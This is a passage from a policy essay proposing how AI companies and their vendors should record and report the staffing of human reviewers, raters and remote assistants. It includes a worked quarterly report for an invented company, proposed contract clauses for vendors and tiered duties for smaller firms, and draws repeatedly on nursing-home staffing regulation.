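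If each vendor invented its own identifiers, someone who worked for two vendors would appear as two people. An independent auditor could prevent this by running a service that combines a worker's identity document number with a secret key, returns a scrambled code, and deletes the document number. The same person would then get the same code at every vendor. Without the secret key, anyone who knew the scrambling method could run through all billion possible nine-digit numbers on an ordinary computer and match codes to people. Vendors would also have to agree on which document to use, since a passport and a driving licence would produce different codes.

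Even with perfect identifiers, a staffing report would count the owner of a rented account rather than the person using it. Vendors should therefore check at random times who is working, and report how often the check fails. If 12 of 300 checks fail, about 4% of working sessions probably involve the wrong person, give or take 2 percentage points.

Workers may reasonably object that a badly designed register would give companies an excuse to monitor them more. But the table requires only shift times and daily totals, which most vendors already have for their invoices. The vendor should keep the names and give the client only the codes. It should report sickness to the client only as a rate for the whole site.

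Publishing individual records, as CMS does, would be a mistake here. If a company has only one Hungarian-speaking reviewer, using an identifier in place of a name does little to hide them from users they have banned. Accredited researchers could instead examine the records on a secure computer, and could still find flaws like the one in CMS's turnover measure.

### The external report

The external report contains totals and averages for each role. These figures need fixed definitions:

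- **Average on duty** is the hours that staff were available for work, divided by the hours in the quarter.
- **Minimum on duty** is the smallest number available in any full hour.
- **Turnover** follows the standard formula and includes everyone who worked at all. A second version weights leavers by hours.
- **Median tenure** is the time the middle worker has spent on the project.
- **Training** is the median number of hours before a worker's first unsupervised decision.
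- **Peak utilisation** is the highest utilisation over any full hour.
- **Waiting time** runs from the moment an item arrives until a person opens it. The report gives the median, the longest wait and the 99th percentile, which only 1% of items exceed.
- **Vendor share** is the proportion of hours worked by people whom vendors engage.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor committee has already recommended separate counts of contingent workers and a turnover rate, though not for each role. For content moderators, the report should also give staffing and the number of posts for each language, as Tonneau and colleagues propose. Software should check the file for impossible entries before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend for the EU's reports.

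The report should be slightly different for preference raters. Waiting times and minimum staffing matter much less for them, because delaying a comparison over a weekend harms no one. The effective number of raters would be more useful, as it shows how far the training data depend on a few people.

Driverless vehicle companies would probably object that the figures reveal trade secrets. Reporting utilisation would avoid most of this problem, because it combines the number of requests with the time each one takes. Suppose a company has 70 assistants on duty and utilisation of 0.6. A rival can work out that requests keep 42 people busy, but not whether the cars send 2,520 requests an hour that take a minute each or 252 that take ten minutes. The figure would show the public whether there are enough people to help without revealing much about the quality of the software. Companies could give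 the two components to the regulator in confidence.

The report sets no minimum number of staff. Nobody yet knows the right number of reviewers for a chatbot, and minimum standards have proved fragile even in nursing homes, where researchers have studied staffing for decades. The Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a report by Democratic staff, recounts how Congress delayed new federal staffing standards in 2025 and the Trump administration then abolished them. The payroll data remain available, and the Long Term Care Community Coalition, a campaign group, still republishes them every quarter, as in *Nursing Home Staffing Q2 2026* (2026).

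### A quarterly report from an invented company

Suppose an AI company has 250 people who review flagged chats, of whom 100 are its own employees and 150 work for a vendor. Everyone is available for 34 hours a week. In the quarter from July to September, they review 900,000 chats at an average of five minutes each. The company might tell the public that "250 trained reviewers work around the clock", and that the number hasn't changed since June. Its full report would look like this:

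| Figure | Own employees | Vendor staff | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at end of quarter | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Average on duty | 20.2 | 30.4 | 50.6 |
| Minimum on duty | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Turnover, year to June | 16% | 149% | 96% |
| Median tenure | 26 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Initial training | 120 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of hours | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Decisions overturned on recheck | 3% | 7% | 5.4% |
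| Average utilisation | | | 0.68 |
| Peak utilisation | | | 1.79 |
| Waiting time: median | | | 2 minutes |
| Waiting time: 99th percentile | | | 2.5 hours |
| Waiting time: longest | | | 3.9 hours |

The headcount and the average utilisation both look healthy. The trouble is on Saturday nights, when only 14 people are on duty. Between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., 300 flagged chats arrive every hour, but 14 reviewers can handle only

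14 × 12 = 168 an hour

The queue grows by 132 chats an hour and reaches 660 by 3 a.m. If no more reviewers arrive until 7 a.m., the next chat to join the queue waits 660 / 168, or about 3.9 hours. If that chat describes an attack planned for Sunday morning, the review could come too late to help prevent it.

The delays affect only about 3% of the week's chats, so the median wait doesn't show them. A 95th percentile, which many companies use for response times, wouldn't either.

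A regulator would also see that none of the company's own employees, who are far more experienced, work at the quietest hour. With annual turnover of 149%, about 31% of the vendor's staff have been there for less than three months, so perhaps four of the 14 people on duty are beginners. Vendor staff also get a fifth as much training as the company's employees and make more than twice as many mistakes. This doesn't prove that the training is to blame, because the vendor might be getting harder cases, but the regulator would know to ask about both.

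Keeping up with 300 chats an hour takes 25 reviewers, so the company needs 11 more for five hours a week. That adds up to 55 hours, less than two people's combined working week. Since average utilisation is 0.68, the company could move reviewers from quieter shifts without hiring anyone. A regulator who saw only the headcount might have demanded 50 more reviewers without changing the staffing on Saturday nights.

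Readers can also check the figures against one another. The chats took 75,000 hours to review, and the team was available for 110,500, which gives the reported utilisation of 0.68. A company that made up one of these numbers would have to change the others, and the vendor's invoices, to match.

If the company replaced its vendor in October, median tenure would drop from 10 months to less than three in the next report. The change would take longer to appear in the turnover figures, because under a 90-day rule nobody can confirm a departure until three months later. This is why the report for September gives turnover only up to June.

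### Who receives what

Different readers need different amounts of detail.

| Recipient | What it receives | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Board | All figures by vendor and site, sickness rates, any data that vendors have failed to supply | Monthly |
| Regulator, in confidence | Figures by vendor, site, language and hour of the day, with a right to inspect the register | Quarterly, within 45 days |
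| Public | Figures for each role across the whole company, with groups of fewer than ten people merged | Quarterly, within 60 days |

A named executive should sign the report. The regulator should audit some companies at random, comparing their registers with payrolls and invoices, and should vary its audit criteria. According to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Peels Back Curtain on Why Providers Receive PBJ Audits* (2018), CMS changes its criteria every quarter, which makes it harder for homes to prepare for an audit.

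Someone then has to use the data. HHS OIG found that CMS held records of days when homes reported less nursing time than the law required, 65% of them at weekends, but didn't use those records to enforce the daily requirements. Years later CMS was still flagging only homes with no registered nurse hours at all, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds CMS Staffing Data Use Falls Short* (2025). A quarterly report is also too slow for an emergency. Some events should therefore oblige a company to tell the regulator at once:

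- utilisation stays above 1 for 15 minutes among remote assistants, or for four hours among reviewers of flagged chats;
- nobody certified for an urgent type of case is on duty for an hour;
- a fifth of the people in a role leave, or the company replaces them, within 30 days;
- more than 5% of random checks find someone other than the registered worker.

A company would have 24 hours to report the first two and five working days for the others. Under these thresholds, the invented company would have to report its first bad Saturday. The thresholds are only starting points, but past cases suggest they are about right. On the night of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, so a 15-minute limit would probably have caught the episode but a four-hour limit would not. xAI dismissed a third of its raters in one evening, and Meta's change of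 vendor in Nairobi was meant to replace the whole team.

Some companies would rush their reviewers to keep utilisation under 1, so the regulator also needs to see handling times and error rates. A company could also assign its best reviewers to the decisions it expects to recheck, so the decisions to recheck should be chosen at random after the reviewers have finished.

### Contract clauses for vendors

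None of this works unless vendors supply the data. Their contracts with AI developers should include the following terms:

1. The vendor sends the register's fields every month, in a format that is the same for all of the client's vendors.
2. Anyone who hasn't worked on the project for 90 days counts as having left it, even if they still work for the vendor.
3. The same duties apply to subcontractors, including any company that sits between the client and the workers.
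4. The client's auditor may compare a sample of records with the vendor's payroll and speak to workers in private.
5. Workers keep their identifiers if the project moves to another vendor.
6. The client holds back part of its payment until complete data arrive.
7. Neither side may use the register to discipline or blacklist individual workers.

The third clause would have mattered in Nairobi, where Sama's parent company was an intermediary between Meta and the moderators. The fifth would help a company that drops a vendor, as OpenAI did with Scale AI, see how many experienced raters it has kept. The last clause matters because Sama's moderators alleged that their next potential employer rejected them for having worked at Sama.

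Vendors might fear losing business if they report high turnover, but if every vendor has to report, honest ones won't lose out to those that withhold their figures. A client that receives no data should have to publish "not supplied", and the regulator should treat its turnover as high. CMS similarly gives nursing homes with missing or erroneous data the lowest possible turnover score.

### The cost to smaller companies

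A start-up with six reviewers can keep its register in a spreadsheet but would struggle to produce an audited quarterly report, so an exemption for small companies makes sense. However, an abrupt threshold can also do damage.

California requires a minimum level of staffing in nursing homes with at least 100 beds. *Avoiding Regulation* (Cheng and League, 2026) found that homes there were 158 times as likely to be just below the threshold as just above it. The rule had little effect on staffing in the homes it covered. Homes that stayed small to avoid it reduced access to care, particularly for disadvantaged patients.

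A threshold based on the number of oversight workers would be even worse. If the duty began at 100 reviewers, a company with 99 would have a reason not to hire another, however long its queue. The threshold should depend on something a company wants to increase anyway, such as users or vehicles, and the duties should grow in stages. A company with a million users might keep the register and publish its headcount, turnover and longest wait once a year. At ten million, it would add the remaining figures. At 45 million, where the EU's strictest platform rules begin, it would report every quarter and pay for an audit.

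The regulator could also provide the software. CMS lets nursing homes use its submission system for free, and homes without a compatible payroll system can enter their hours by hand. By 2018, more than 14,000 homes were submitting payroll records, and many of these homes were far smaller and poorer than any company with 45 million users.
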